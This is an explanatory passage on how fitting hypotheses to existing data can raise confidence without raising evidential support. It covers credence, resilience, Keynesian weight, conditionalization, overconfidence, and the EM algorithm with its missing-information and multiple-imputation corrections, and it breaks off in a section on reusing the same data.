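# Whether fitting hypotheses to data can raise confidence without raising support

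## Confidence, support and evidence

Formal epistemology uses mathematics and logic to study knowledge and reasoning. One of its main concerns is how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis, which is the first case study in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015). In related work, statisticians design procedures that draw conclusions from data, and psychologists measure how sure people are and how often they are right. Researchers in all three fields use the term "agent" for anything that assigns probabilities to claims and revises those probabilities, such as a person, a statistical procedure or a machine that learns.

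On the standard account, an agent changes its probabilities when new evidence arrives. But in much actual learning, the agent adjusts its hypotheses until they fit data it already has. Consider a volcanologist with a record of forty past eruptions of one volcano. Her first theory fits the record passably and leads her to think an eruption within ten years is 60% likely. She then reworks the theory, changing its account of how magma collects, until it fits all forty eruptions closely. The new version puts the probability at 90%. She has gained no new evidence in the meantime, so is she entitled to be more confident?

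Perhaps she found something in the record that she had previously missed. Or perhaps she adjusted the theory until it fitted, in which case a quite different record might have left her just as sure. An onlooker would see the same forty eruptions and the same rise in confidence from 60% to 90% in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to separate how sure she is from how sure she should be, given her evidence.

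### Credence and two senses of confidence

A credence is a degree of belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. Most writers on the subject think that credences should obey the rules of probability, which require that none is negative and that they add up to 1 across a set of possibilities of which exactly one holds. A well-known argument for this appeals to bets. Suppose that an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim will pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. If the agent also has credence 0.30 in the claim's negation, it will pay up to $30 for the same bet on the negation. The two bets together can then cost it $105 and will return $100 whatever happens. One objection is that a person may be very sure of something and still hate betting. Some philosophers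 argue from accuracy instead. They say that for any credences that break the rules, there are other credences that are closer to the truth however things turn out.

"Confidence" is a looser word, and two of its meanings matter here. Suppose Ana and Bruno are about to see a coin tossed. Ana has never seen the coin before, while Bruno has watched 1,000 tosses of it, 500 of which came up heads. Both give heads a credence of 0.5. In one sense, confidence is how far a credence is from 0.5, so neither of them has any confidence about the toss. This report calls that distance extremity. A credence of 0.9 is more extreme than one of 0.6, and as extreme as one of 0.1.

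Now let the coin land heads ten times running. If Ana and Bruno both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, a formula that goes back to Laplace gives their new credences: after *n* tosses with *h* heads, the credence in heads next time is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ana goes from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92. Bruno goes from 0.5 to 511/1,012, which is about 0.505. His credence was much harder to shift, and this is the second sense of confidence, resilience. The two senses can come apart in either direction. Ana's 0.92 is now quite extreme but still fragile, as ten tails would take it straight back to 0.5. (Confidence can also mean trust in incoming data, a separate matter that comes up with the repeated use of data.)

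Resilience is always relative to a particular kind of information. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, describes an urn of 100 misprinted coins, 60 with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone about to toss a coin from this urn should have a credence of 0.6 in heads, and so should someone about to toss an ordinary coin that they know is biased 60% towards heads. But a single toss of the coin from the urn shows how every later toss will land, so it moves the credence to 1 or 0, whereas earlier tosses of the biased coin should not change the credence at all.

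### The direction of evidence and its weight

Bruno has evidence that Ana lacks, even though it favours neither side. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated this difference in 1878 with a bag of beans. Someone hides one bean from a large bag, and an observer has to judge its colour by drawing others, looking at each and putting it back. After one white bean and one black, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems to be about even. After a thousand draws, half of them white, it still seems even, but the observer can now rely on that figure in a long series of bets. Peirce concluded that "not one number but two are requisite" to express the proper state of belief, one for the inferred probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. He thought it made no sense to call the chance even when there is no knowledge at all, so he would have rejected Ana's 0.5.

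Peirce was arguing against the idea that belief should follow a simple balance of reasons. On that idea, each black bean drawn is an independent argument that the hidden bean is black, each white bean is an equal argument against it, and only the difference between the two counts matters. That difference is twenty after drawing twenty black beans in a row, and also after drawing 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones. But most people would be fairly sure that the hidden bean is black after the first result, and would give it an even chance of being black after the second.

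Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called the second quantity the weight of an argument. Weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence, while probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. A new piece of relevant evidence may therefore lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight. A claim and its negation have the same weight, because being closer to proving one means being equally close to disproving the other. In Keynes's example, one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first.

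Keynes denied that weight is simply a small margin of error, which statisticians know how to calculate. Suppose that a quantity may be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most probable, and that further evidence then rules out 6 and 7. There is more evidence than before, but the remaining possibilities can lie further from the best guess on average, so the margin of error grows. In scientific work, weight usually rises as the margin of error shrinks, as it does for Bruno, but an agent that learns something relevant may have good reason to become less sure.

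Weight still has no standard formalization, as Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. Keynes thought that we can compare two bodies of evidence by weight only in special cases, chiefly when one includes the other, and he doubted whether the theory had much practical significance. Peden defends a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which takes evidence to justify a range of probabilities and measures weight by how imprecise that range is. Part of the motive is Karl Popper's paradox of ideal evidence. Bruno's 1,000 tosses left the probability of heads the same as before he had any evidence. If evidence is relevant only when it changes the probability, as a simple definition has it, he has learned nothing relevant. Keynes's own definition already made some room for such cases, since it also counts evidence as relevant if it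 has favourable and unfavourable parts that cancel out.

A rough notion of weight is enough here to show what support has to include. Support for a claim consists of the credence that an agent's total evidence justifies and the degree of resilience it justifies for that credence. The volcanologist could exceed her support by moving her credence to 0.9 when the record justifies 0.6, or by staying at 0.6 and refusing to revise that credence when the next eruption comes early.

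### How a credence should change

The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization. Suppose that a coin leans either towards heads, which then come up three times in four, or towards tails to the same degree, and that an agent gives each hypothesis a credence of one half. Before the first toss its credences in the four possible combinations are these:

| | The toss lands heads | The toss lands tails |
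|---|---|---|
| The coin leans towards heads | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| The coin leans towards tails | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The toss lands heads. The agent sets the two combinations in the right-hand column to zero, because they conflict with what it has seen. The other two, 3/8 and 1/8, add up to one half, so the agent doubles both to get 3/4 and 1/4. Its credence that the coin leans towards heads has gone from 0.5 to 0.75. Doubling keeps the ratio between the remaining combinations at three to one, which is reasonable because heads occurred in both, so seeing it gives no reason to favour either.

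*Conditionalization*, a chapter for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, states the rule in general form. If *E* is everything that the agent has learned, its new credence in any claim *A* should equal its old credence in *A* on the supposition that *E* is true:

new *p*(*A*) = *p*(*A* | *E*) = *p*(*A* and *E*) / *p*(*E*)

In the example this is 3/8 divided by 1/2. *E* must be everything the agent has learned. If a friend who only ever mentions heads reports the toss, the agent has learned both that the coin fell heads and that the friend spoke, and it must conditionalize on both.

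The volcanologist is already certain of the forty eruptions, so conditionalizing on them again rules out nothing and leaves her credences unchanged. If she had good reason to move from 0.6 to 0.9, it must have been something other than conditionalizing on the eruptions again.

Conditionalization also limits what an agent can expect of its own future credences. The limit follows from the law of total probability, an elementary theorem that splits the probability of a claim into two cases:

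*p*(*A*) = *p*(*A* | *E*) × *p*(*E*) + *p*(*A* | not-*E*) × *p*(not-*E*)

Suppose that the agent is about to learn whether *E* is true, and nothing else, and will conditionalize on the answer. Its credence in *A* will then be *p*(*A* | *E*) if the answer is yes and *p*(*A* | not-*E*) if it is no. The average of these two credences, weighted by how probable the agent now thinks each answer is, equals its present credence in *A*. For the coin, the average is one half of 3/4 plus one half of 1/4, which is 1/2, the agent's present credence. The same reasoning works for more than two possible answers and, step by step, for any number of observations. This equality is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value.

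An agent with this property cannot expect its credence to drift in a particular direction. If it expected its credence in *A* to be higher tomorrow on average, it would have reason to raise it today. This applies only to the agent's own expectations, and somebody who knows more may expect something else. An onlooker who knows that the coin leans towards heads gives the agent a 3/4 chance of moving up to 0.75 and a 1/4 chance of moving down to 0.25. The onlooker therefore expects the agent's credence to be 0.625 on average, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

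### Why a Bayesian expects to grow more confident

A Bayesian, meaning an agent that conditionalizes, can still expect to become more confident, as the coin example shows. One toss will move the agent's credence from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, both of which are further from 0.5. The agent therefore knows for certain before the toss that it will become more confident, but not in which hypothesis.

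Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, state the general result: a Bayesian who learns something new must on average become more certain. The derivation is short. Write *c* for the present credence and *C* for the future one. The future distance from one half, *C* − 1/2, is the present distance, *c* − 1/2, plus the movement, *C* − *c*. Square both sides and take the average. The cross term disappears, because by the martingale property the average movement is zero, which leaves

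average of (*C* − 1/2)² = (*c* − 1/2)² + average of (*C* − *c*)²

The last term is positive whenever the evidence might change the credence, so the squared distance from one half must rise on average. Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty by *c*(1 − *c*), which equals 1/4 minus that squared distance, so uncertainty must fall on average.

Squaring the distance from one half matters because the plain distance, though it cannot fall on average, can stay the same. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.75 after its first heads, with another toss to come. A second heads, which it considers 5/8 likely, would raise its credence to 0.9, and tails would return it to 0.5. Its average future credence is therefore still 0.75. The average plain distance from one half also stays at 0.25, while the average squared distance rises from 0.0625 to 0.1. These results concern only averages. In this example, the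 agent has a 3/8 chance of losing on the second toss all the confidence it gained from the first.

Confidence can rise legitimately even when nothing seems to happen. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election if and only if the remaining weeks pass without a gaffe. Suppose three weeks remain, each with an even chance of a gaffe. An observer's credence that the politician will win starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 as each week passes without one. Each quiet week is evidence because a gaffe was possible and would have reduced the credence to zero.

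A rise in confidence is thus not a fault in itself, and it is normal for an agent that expects evidence. The volcanologist's rise is suspect because it is not obvious that her winter's work would have left her less confident if the theory had been hard to fit to the data. The observer of the politician, by contrast, risked losing confidence every week.

### Too confident by what standard

Complaints of overconfidence often leave the standard unstated. Much depends on it, because an agent can fail by one standard and pass by another.

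By one standard, a credence is excessive if it is more extreme, or more resilient, than the agent's total evidence justifies. Dorst reserves "overconfident" for credences more extreme than the agent's evidence makes rational. The evidential standard matters most for the volcanologist, but it is also the hardest to apply because an observer seldom knows what evidence an agent has. Philosophers also disagree about how far evidence determines which credence is rational. Objective Bayesians hold that a given body of evidence permits only one credence, while subjective Bayesians allow at least some choice of starting credences. Dorst points out that even subjective Bayesians can say what credence an agent ought to have now, given its starting credences.

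Accuracy is easier to check, because it only requires waiting to learn the truth. Psychologists mostly check it by measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. But opinions that fit the evidence can still be inaccurate. In one of Dorst's cases, a student holds many false opinions about geography because the teacher handed out an outdated textbook. In another, a coin known to have a 60% chance of landing heads does so only 30 times in 100. Someone who gave heads a probability of 0.6 on each toss was far off but made no error of reasoning. With the urn of misprinted coins, a mismatch is certain in advance. If the owner draws one coin and tosses it ten times, the ten claims that deserved a credence of 0.6 will either all be true or all be false.

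Another standard, which follows from the martingale property, is the agent's own earlier expectations. An agent that could have foreseen which way its credence would move, but did not move it at once, has departed from conditionalization. The essay *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* applies this to politics, arguing that ideological sorting makes people's beliefs evolve predictably. The standard is attractive for studying procedures and machines because applying it does not require knowing the truth or the credence that the evidence justifies. However, an agent with an absurd starting point can satisfy it perfectly. An agent may also properly expect a change that it does not endorse in advance, for instance when it foresees memory loss or another impairment of its judgment.

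If the volcano erupts in the third year, 0.9 was more accurate than 0.6, but the eruption is no evidence that the forty older eruptions justified that confidence. If she could already have predicted in the autumn that her revisions would leave her near 0.9, whatever they turned out to be, she fails the test of her own expectations, and this can be known before anyone learns whether the volcano erupts.

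Psychologists also classify overconfidence by what the agent is too confident about. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used the word for three different things. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and requesting a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. These ranges contain the answer less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation,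 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision.

On hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision, which is being too sure of one's answer, is more persistent. Asking the question differently changes the size of this error but doesn't reverse it. Many studies, however, cannot separate overprecision from overestimation. When people must choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, being too sure of their answer is the same as overestimating their chance of being correct. Moore and Healy estimate that about 74% of studies of overestimation measured confidence item by item in this way.

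Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence at issue when an agent fits hypotheses to data it already has. A statistical procedure doesn't judge its own ability or compare itself with others, but it can spread its probability too narrowly. For a yes-or-no claim, this means a credence too close to 0 or 1. For a quantity such as the bias of a coin, it means too small a range of values, which makes the credence about the next toss too hard to shift, even if it is 0.5. Moore and Healy define overprecision as a distribution narrower than the facts warrant, so a finding of overprecision is primarily about accuracy. Whether the agent's evidence justified a wider distribution is a separate question, and the harder one to answer when someone has revised a hypothesis to fit old data.

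## Learning by filling in what was not observed

The volcanologist has never seen the magma her theory describes. To fit the theory to her eruptions, she had to assume it was roughly right, work out what the magma must have been doing, and then adjust the theory to match. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm does much the same in fixed steps, so we can use it to calculate how much of the final confidence the data support. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) named the algorithm and showed that many existing methods were special cases of it.

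Blood groups were one of the early problems. Everyone inherits two copies of a gene that comes in three variants, A, B and O. People with two As and people with an A and an O all have blood group A, so an ordinary blood test can't distinguish them. A geneticist who knew everyone's pair could find out how common each variant is by counting, but one who knows only the groups has to estimate how many people in group A carry an O, and that depends on how common the variants are. Orchard and Woodbury, in *A Missing Information Principle*, trace their approach to a conversation about this problem in 1946. The geneticist can start by guessing, for example, that 30% of the copies are A and 60% are O. One in five people in group A should then have two As. The geneticist divides the group accordingly, uses the resulting counts to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the guess stops changing.

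Each round turns one set of parameter values into another, and the best-fitting set is one that a further round leaves unchanged. In the published discussion of the 1977 paper, the statistician E. M. L. Beale recalled that he had at first wondered whether this procedure was "a fundamentally circular argument", but he came to see that it was not.

### The two steps

Suppose an agent has data on 100 cases, each of type *a*, *b* or *c*. Forty are known to be *c*, and the other sixty are known only to be *a* or *b*. The observed data are therefore two counts, 40 and 60, whereas the complete data would be three counts, one for each type. The agent starts from the hypothesis that 44% of cases are *a*, 36% are *b* and 20% are *c*. On this hypothesis, 55% of the cases that are *a* or *b* are *a*.

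In the expectation step, or E-step, the agent fills in the hidden data with what it expects given its current hypothesis. It divides the sixty cases into 33 of type *a* and 27 of type *b*. In the maximization step, or M-step, it treats these counts as if it had observed them and picks the hypothesis that makes them most probable. That hypothesis is 33% *a*, 27% *b* and 40% *c*.

The agent now repeats both steps. The share of *a* among the sixty is still 0.55, so the agent divides them into 33 and 27 again. Nothing changes, so EM has finished after one round. It corrected the figure for *c* from 20% to 40%, which the record justifies, and left the share of *a* unchanged, because the record contains no evidence about it.

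Filling in a best guess is enough when the hypothesis depends only on counts, but may not be enough otherwise. Suppose a missing measurement has an expected value of 0 but could easily have been 1 or −1. If the agent fills in 0, its measurements will look less spread out than they are. For data of this kind, Dempster and colleagues fill in both the measurement's expected value and its expected square.

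### Jeffrey's rule

The E-step turns out to be an instance of a rule that philosophers already knew. Richard Jeffrey proposed it for experiences that change some probabilities without making anything certain. A traveller who hears a muffled station announcement may become 70% sure that her train is late, yet be unable to name anything she has learned for certain and could conditionalize on. Let *A*₁, …, *A*ᵣ be possibilities of which exactly one holds, and let ρ₁, …, ρᵣ be the new probabilities that experience has given them. Jeffrey's rule sets the new probability of any claim *B* to

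new *p*(*B*) = ρ₁ × *p*(*B* | *A*₁) + … + ρᵣ × *p*(*B* | *A*ᵣ)

This formula follows from requiring that the possibilities *A*₁, …, *A*ᵣ receive their new probabilities and that the probability of *B* given each of them stay the same. Among all the distributions that give these possibilities their new probabilities, the rule selects the one that departs least from the old distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If one of the ρs is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

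Couso and Dubois prove in *Belief revision and the EM algorithm* (2016) that the E-step applies this rule to the current hypothesis. The possibilities are the categories the record can distinguish, and the new probabilities are their recorded frequencies. In the example, "*a* or *b*" gets 0.6 and *c* gets 0.4, so the new probability of *a* is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.33. The M-step then fits a hypothesis to what Couso and Dubois call a "fake sample", here the one with counts of 33, 27 and 40.

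In the fake sample, the counts of 60 and 40 are observed, but the agent's previous opinion determines how the 60 are divided. Jeffrey's rule preserves that opinion by design.

The rule's revision also does not depend on the size of the record. If the agent had seen only ten cases, four of type *c* and six unlabelled, the frequencies and the revision would have been the same. EM supplies only one of Peirce's two numbers, the probability, so anyone who also wants the other, the amount of knowledge behind it, has to calculate that separately.

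### Why the fit never gets worse

EM's main attraction is that no round can lower the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data. The proof is short. Let *y* be the observed data and *x* one way of filling in the rest. For any hypothesis, the probability of *x* and *y* together is the probability of *y* times the probability of *x* given *y*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

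log *p*(*y*) = log *p*(*x*, *y*) − log *p*(*x* | *y*)

We average both sides over all the ways of filling in the data, weighting each by its probability under the old hypothesis. The left side stays the same because it doesn't contain *x*. We then replace the old hypothesis with the new one, keeping the weights fixed. The average of the first term on the right cannot fall, because the M-step chooses the hypothesis that maximizes it. The average of log *p*(*x* | *y*) cannot rise. By Gibbs's inequality, such an average is greatest when the probabilities inside the logarithm equal the weights, as they did under the old hypothesis. The formula subtracts this second average, so the left side cannot fall.

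Dempster and colleagues prove this for EM in general, and *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) uses the same argument for Jeffrey's rule. In the example, the starting hypothesis gave "*a* or *b*" a probability of 0.8 and *c* a probability of 0.2, so its likelihood was proportional to 0.8⁶⁰ × 0.2⁴⁰. The revised hypothesis's likelihood is proportional to 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, which is about 35,000 times as large.

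Such a figure means that the revised hypothesis fits the record much better, not that it is 35,000 times as likely to be true. Pinzón and Palamidessi show that each gain in log-likelihood, divided by the number of observations, equals the amount by which the predicted frequencies move closer to the recorded ones. After one round the agent predicts 60% and 40%, exactly as recorded, and no hypothesis can fit better. But a hypothesis under which *a* makes up nine-tenths of the sixty, or none of them, fits equally well.

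Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, calls a learner wiser when its new opinion makes the evidence more probable than its old one did. An example in the paper shows that becoming wiser in this sense can mean little. A disease affects 5% of a population. A test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 40% of those without it. Three tests give two positive results and one negative. If all three are from the same person, conditionalizing on them lowers the probability that this person is ill to 4.3%, because a sick person would rarely test negative. Jeffrey's rule treats the results as frequencies, as if each test came from a different person, and raises the estimated share of sick people to 7.3%. Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred academic colleagues and found limited agreement among the seventeen who answered.

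*Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map* (2026) points out in an appendix that applying Jeffrey's rule repeatedly to the same frequencies is a form of EM. In Jacobs's example, the repetition raises the estimated rate of illness from 5% to 7.3% and eventually to 53%. The fit improves at every step and becomes perfect at 53%, because a population with that rate of illness would produce positive results two-thirds of the time. But someone with good grounds for the 5% estimate should not replace it with 53% because of three test results.

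To work out how probable the hypotheses are from how well they fit, the agent needs a prior, meaning its credences in them before it saw the data. Dempster and colleagues note that EM can use one. The agent adds the logarithm of the prior to the quantity it maximizes in the M-step, and the algorithm then climbs towards the most probable hypothesis instead of the best-fitting one. But the prior and the record together determine how probable each hypothesis is before the first round begins, so the hypotheses the agent reaches later were already more probable than the one it started from.

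### Four ways to treat the sixty cases

So far the agent has had a single estimate, 0.55, for the share of *a* among the sixty cases. To see what happens to its confidence, we need to know how firmly it holds that estimate. We can conveniently represent this with a Beta distribution, which spreads credence over the possible values of a share. Beta(11, 9), for example, describes an agent that first treated every value as equally likely and then identified ten cases of *a* and eight of *b*. The distribution's mean is 11/20, or 0.55, which matches Laplace's formula, and its standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.109.

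Four agents begin with a best estimate of 0.55, see the same 100 cases, and treat the sixty unlabelled ones differently:

| Agent | What it does with the sixty cases | Share of *a* afterwards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a Beta(11, 9) prior | Conditionalizes on the fact that they are *a* or *b* | 0.55 | 0.109 |
| Ordinary EM | Divides them into 33 and 27 and refits | 0.55 | Gives none |
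| Counter of imputed cases | Adds 33 and 27 to its Beta(11, 9) prior as if it had observed them | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Hard assigner | Gives every case to the likelier type and refits | 1 | Gives none |

The others are judged against the Bayesian. The probability of getting sixty unlabelled cases and forty of type *c* depends on how common *c* is, but not on the share of *a* among the rest. Conditionalization therefore leaves Beta(11, 9) unchanged, provided that the agent didn't treat the frequency of *c* as evidence about that share.

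Ordinary EM also avoids this error, because it gives a best-fitting hypothesis with no measure of spread. The error arises when someone calculates the spread as if the filled-in data had been observed.

The third agent makes this mistake. It moves from Beta(11, 9) to Beta(44, 36), as though it had identified sixty more cases. The mean is still 0.55, so anyone who looks only at the best estimate won't notice the mistake. But the estimate is now much harder to shift. If somebody then identifies twenty more cases, five of type *a* and fifteen of type *b*, the Bayesian's estimate drops to 0.40, but the third agent's drops only to 0.49. Imputing the missing labels (filling them in) and counting them has also raised the third agent's credence that *a* is more common than *b* from 0.68 to 0.82, and the agent could have predicted this rise as soon as it knew that sixty unlabelled cases were coming.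 Another round of imputing and counting would raise this credence again, as can happen whenever an agent uses the same data more than once.

*Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (Zellner, 1988) describes this fault in general terms. Zellner treats inference as a process that takes in and puts out information, and proves that, on a logarithmic measure, Bayes's theorem yields exactly as much information as the prior and the data contain. He considers any rule that adds extraneous information unsatisfactory. In a published comment, José Bernardo was not convinced by Zellner's measure of the information in a likelihood, but the case of the sixty does not depend on the choice of measure. Another commentator, Bruce Hill, held that statisticians may reformulate their models after seeing the data, but that anyone whose conclusions violate the balance between input and output information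 should identify the source of the violation. Here the source is the agent's own expectations, which it has entered a second time as observations.

The hard assigner makes a different error. Ordinary EM uses soft assignment, which counts each unlabelled case as 0.55 of an *a* and 0.45 of a *b*, whereas hard assignment counts the whole case as the likelier type. Although *a* is the better guess for any single case, the agent makes that guess sixty times, refits its hypothesis to sixty cases of *a*, and concludes that *b* doesn't occur. The chance that all sixty cases were *a* is less than one in a trillion under the hypothesis it started from. If it had started at 0.45 instead of 0.55, it would have concluded that *a* doesn't occur.

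A check of the fit would not expose the mistake. A hypothesis with 60% *a*, no *b* and 40% *c* gives the record exactly the same likelihood as one with 33%, 27% and 40%. A prior softens the result without curing it. If the hard assigner had added its sixty cases to Beta(11, 9), it would hold Beta(71, 9), with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of only 0.035. (Self-training, in which a language model learns from answers that it produced itself, can involve the same kind of hard assignment.)

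### How much information is missing

The third agent counted every imputed case as a full observation, but in this example each should have counted as zero. In most problems the observed data reveal something about the hidden data, so the right value is somewhere between zero and one, and statisticians can calculate it.

They measure the information that data contain about an unknown quantity by how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If the peak is sharp, values slightly to either side fit much worse, and the data narrow the quantity down well. In large samples, the standard error of the estimate, meaning the typical size of its error, is roughly one divided by the square root of the information. Orchard and Woodbury show that

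observed information = complete-data information − missing information

The complete-data information is what the agent would have if nothing were hidden. Orchard and Woodbury call the missing part the lost information, and the resulting extra variance the "hidden variance". A textbook chapter, also called *Missing Information Principle*, credits Tom Louis with a practical way to find the missing part after EM has finished. Different ways of filling in the hidden data give the complete-data log-likelihood different slopes at the estimate, and the missing information is the variance of these slopes. If all plausible ways of filling in the data give nearly the same slope, little information is missing.

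When an agent estimates a share *s* from *n* identified cases, the information is *n*/(*s*(1 − *s*)). Sixty identified cases with a share of 0.55 would therefore provide 60/(0.55 × 0.45), or about 242. Nobody has identified any of the sixty, so the observed information is zero and all 242 is missing. The third agent added exactly this amount to its precision, the reciprocal of the variance, which rose from 85 for Beta(11, 9) to 327 for Beta(44, 36).

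Dempster and colleagues illustrate EM with a case in which only part of the information is missing. The data come from a genetics problem with 197 animals in four categories, which contain 125, 18, 20 and 34 animals. According to the genetic model, the probabilities of the categories depend on a single unknown quantity θ between 0 and 1:

1/2 + θ/4, (1 − θ)/4, (1 − θ)/4, θ/4

The first category is awkward because it mixes a part that depends on θ with a part that doesn't. If we knew how many of the 125 animals belonged to each part, we could estimate θ by dividing the number of animals in the two θ/4 groups by the number in all the groups that depend on θ. So we treat the split of the 125 as hidden data. *Example of E-M*, a worked version of the problem, compares the split to a coin toss for each animal, with a probability of θ/(2 + θ) of landing in the θ/4 part.

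If θ starts at 0.5, each of the 125 animals in the first category has probability 0.2 of belonging to the θ/4 part, so the E-step assigns 25 of them to it. The M-step then gives (25 + 34)/(25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 59/97, or about 0.608. Further rounds give 0.624, 0.6265 and 0.6268, and the estimate settles at 0.627. Unlike in the hundred cases, the starting value does not affect the result. The other three categories also depend on θ, so their counts indicate how the first one divides.

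At the end, the E-step assigns about 29.8 of the 125 animals to the θ/4 part. Someone who treated this division as observed would be estimating a share from 29.8 + 34 + 18 + 20, or about 101.8, animals. The complete-data information would be 435.3 and the standard error 0.048. But the division was not observed and could have been different. Subtracting the missing information, 57.8, leaves 377.5 and gives a correct standard error of 0.051, about 7% larger. The data therefore provide as much information as about 88 fully identified animals would.

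The error is only 7% here, but it grows quickly as the missing fraction of the information increases. The speed at which EM converges shows how large that fraction is. In the genetics example, each later round reduces the distance from the final estimate to about 13.28% of its previous value, and the missing information is also 13.28% of the total (57.8 out of 435.3). Dempster and colleagues prove that the two percentages agree in general for a single unknown quantity. EM therefore converges more slowly when more information is missing. Among the hundred cases, where all the information about the share is missing, EM never changes the estimated share.

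In the discussion of the 1977 paper, Rolf Sundberg reported applications in which the largest missing fraction was above 98%. At 98%, a standard error that ignores the missing information is a seventh of what it should be. Another participant, T. J. Orchard, had met people who analysed data with 30% missing and assumed this made no difference to their test statistics. Their software had filled in the gaps very efficiently but ignored the extra variance.

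### Multiple imputation

Donald Rubin, one of the three authors of the 1977 paper, later developed what is now the standard repair. Orchard and Woodbury had already described drawing many samples of the missing data to see how much the estimates vary. In Rubin's method, multiple imputation, the agent makes several completed copies of the data. For each copy it draws a value of the unknown quantity at random from its current credences, and then uses that value to draw the hidden data at random. It analyses each copy as if it were real, which gives an estimate and a variance for each. The final estimate is the average of the separate ones. With *m* copies, its variance is

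total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*

where *W* is the average of the variances within the copies, and *B* is the variance of the estimates between them. The term 1/*m* corrects for the limited number of copies. *W* is the uncertainty that would remain if the hidden data were known. *B* is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them, and an agent with only one completed copy has no way to see it.

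The method gives the right answer for the hundred cases. In one copy, the agent may draw a share of 0.62 and then 38 cases of *a*, moving its estimate to 0.61. In another, it may draw 0.45 and then 26 cases, for an estimate of 0.46. Over a very large number of copies, *W* comes to 0.0029 and *B* to 0.0088. The square root of their total, 0.0118, is 0.109, which is the standard deviation the Bayesian had from the start. The third agent had a single copy, of 33 and 27, so it had only the equivalent of *W*.

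The agent must draw a new share for each copy. If it used 0.55 every time and drew only the sixty cases at random, the copies would vary by chance but would not reflect its uncertainty about the share. The standard deviation would be 0.073, which is still too small. Like ordinary EM, multiple imputation in its usual form assumes that values are not missing because of what they would have been.

### When EM misleads

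A better standard error doesn't help if the estimate itself is arbitrary. Couso and Dubois warn against using EM when the hypotheses are so flexible that they can match any way of filling in the data. In their example, somebody rolls a die that may be loaded and reports only whether the result is odd or even. Every die whose probability of an even result matches the reported frequency fits the reports equally well. EM reaches one of these dice after one round and stops there, and which one it reaches depends on the starting point. An agent that starts by assuming a fair die ends with 2, 4 and 6 equally likely, while one that starts by assuming a die loaded towards 6 ends with 6 still more likely than 2 or 4. The hundred cases have the same structure, with "*a* or *b*" in place of "even".

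Dempster and colleagues call such a set of equally good hypotheses a ridge in the likelihood. They prove that EM will settle at one point on a ridge. This is useful, but it can mislead an unwary user, because a run that has settled on an arbitrary point looks like any other successful run.

Even when the data do bear on the hidden part, the likelihood may have several peaks. In the discussion of the 1977 paper, Gordon Murray gave an example with twelve pairs of measurements. Eight pairs lack one member, and the four complete ones show no correlation. Yet the likelihood has two equally high peaks, at a positive and a negative correlation of the same size. An agent that starts with a slight leaning in either direction will find that the data seem to confirm it. Murray also ran EM from two starting points on many simulated data sets, and it was not unusual for about 5% of them to yield different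 answers. On one real data set with eight variables, the two runs agreed about almost everything, but their estimates of one variance differed by a factor of 30. Running the algorithm from several starting points is an easy precaution against both ridges and multiple peaks, though it can miss some.

Couso and Dubois's other warning concerns overlapping reports. Suppose the person rolling the die says either "3 or less" or "3 or more". When the die lands on 3, both statements are true, and the reporter chooses between them in some unknown way. An analyst might score each hypothesis by the probability that the statements are true. A die that always lands on 3 would then win whatever the reporter said, because both statements would be true every time. This mistake is like forgetting that a friend only ever mentions heads. The analyst has learned that the reporter made one statement and not the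 other, and the probabilities of the two must add up to 1. A proper likelihood therefore needs another parameter, the probability that the reporter says "3 or less" when the die lands on 3. With this parameter, the die that always lands on 3 loses its advantage. But the reports still don't show whether a roll was a 1 or a 2, so EM will keep whatever ratio between their probabilities it started with.

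## Using the same data more than once

An agent can count evidence it doesn't have by updating twice on the same data, even if it observed that data in full.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin ten times and sees seven heads. If it began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one update gives it the distribution Beta(8, 4). Its best estimate of the bias is 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and its credence that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the agent takes this result as its prior and updates on the same ten tosses again, it gets Beta(15, 7) and its credence rises to 0.96. After ten updates it has Beta(71, 31), with a standard deviation of 0.045 and a credence above 0.9999. It would have the same distribution if it had tossed the coin a hundred times and seen seventy heads.

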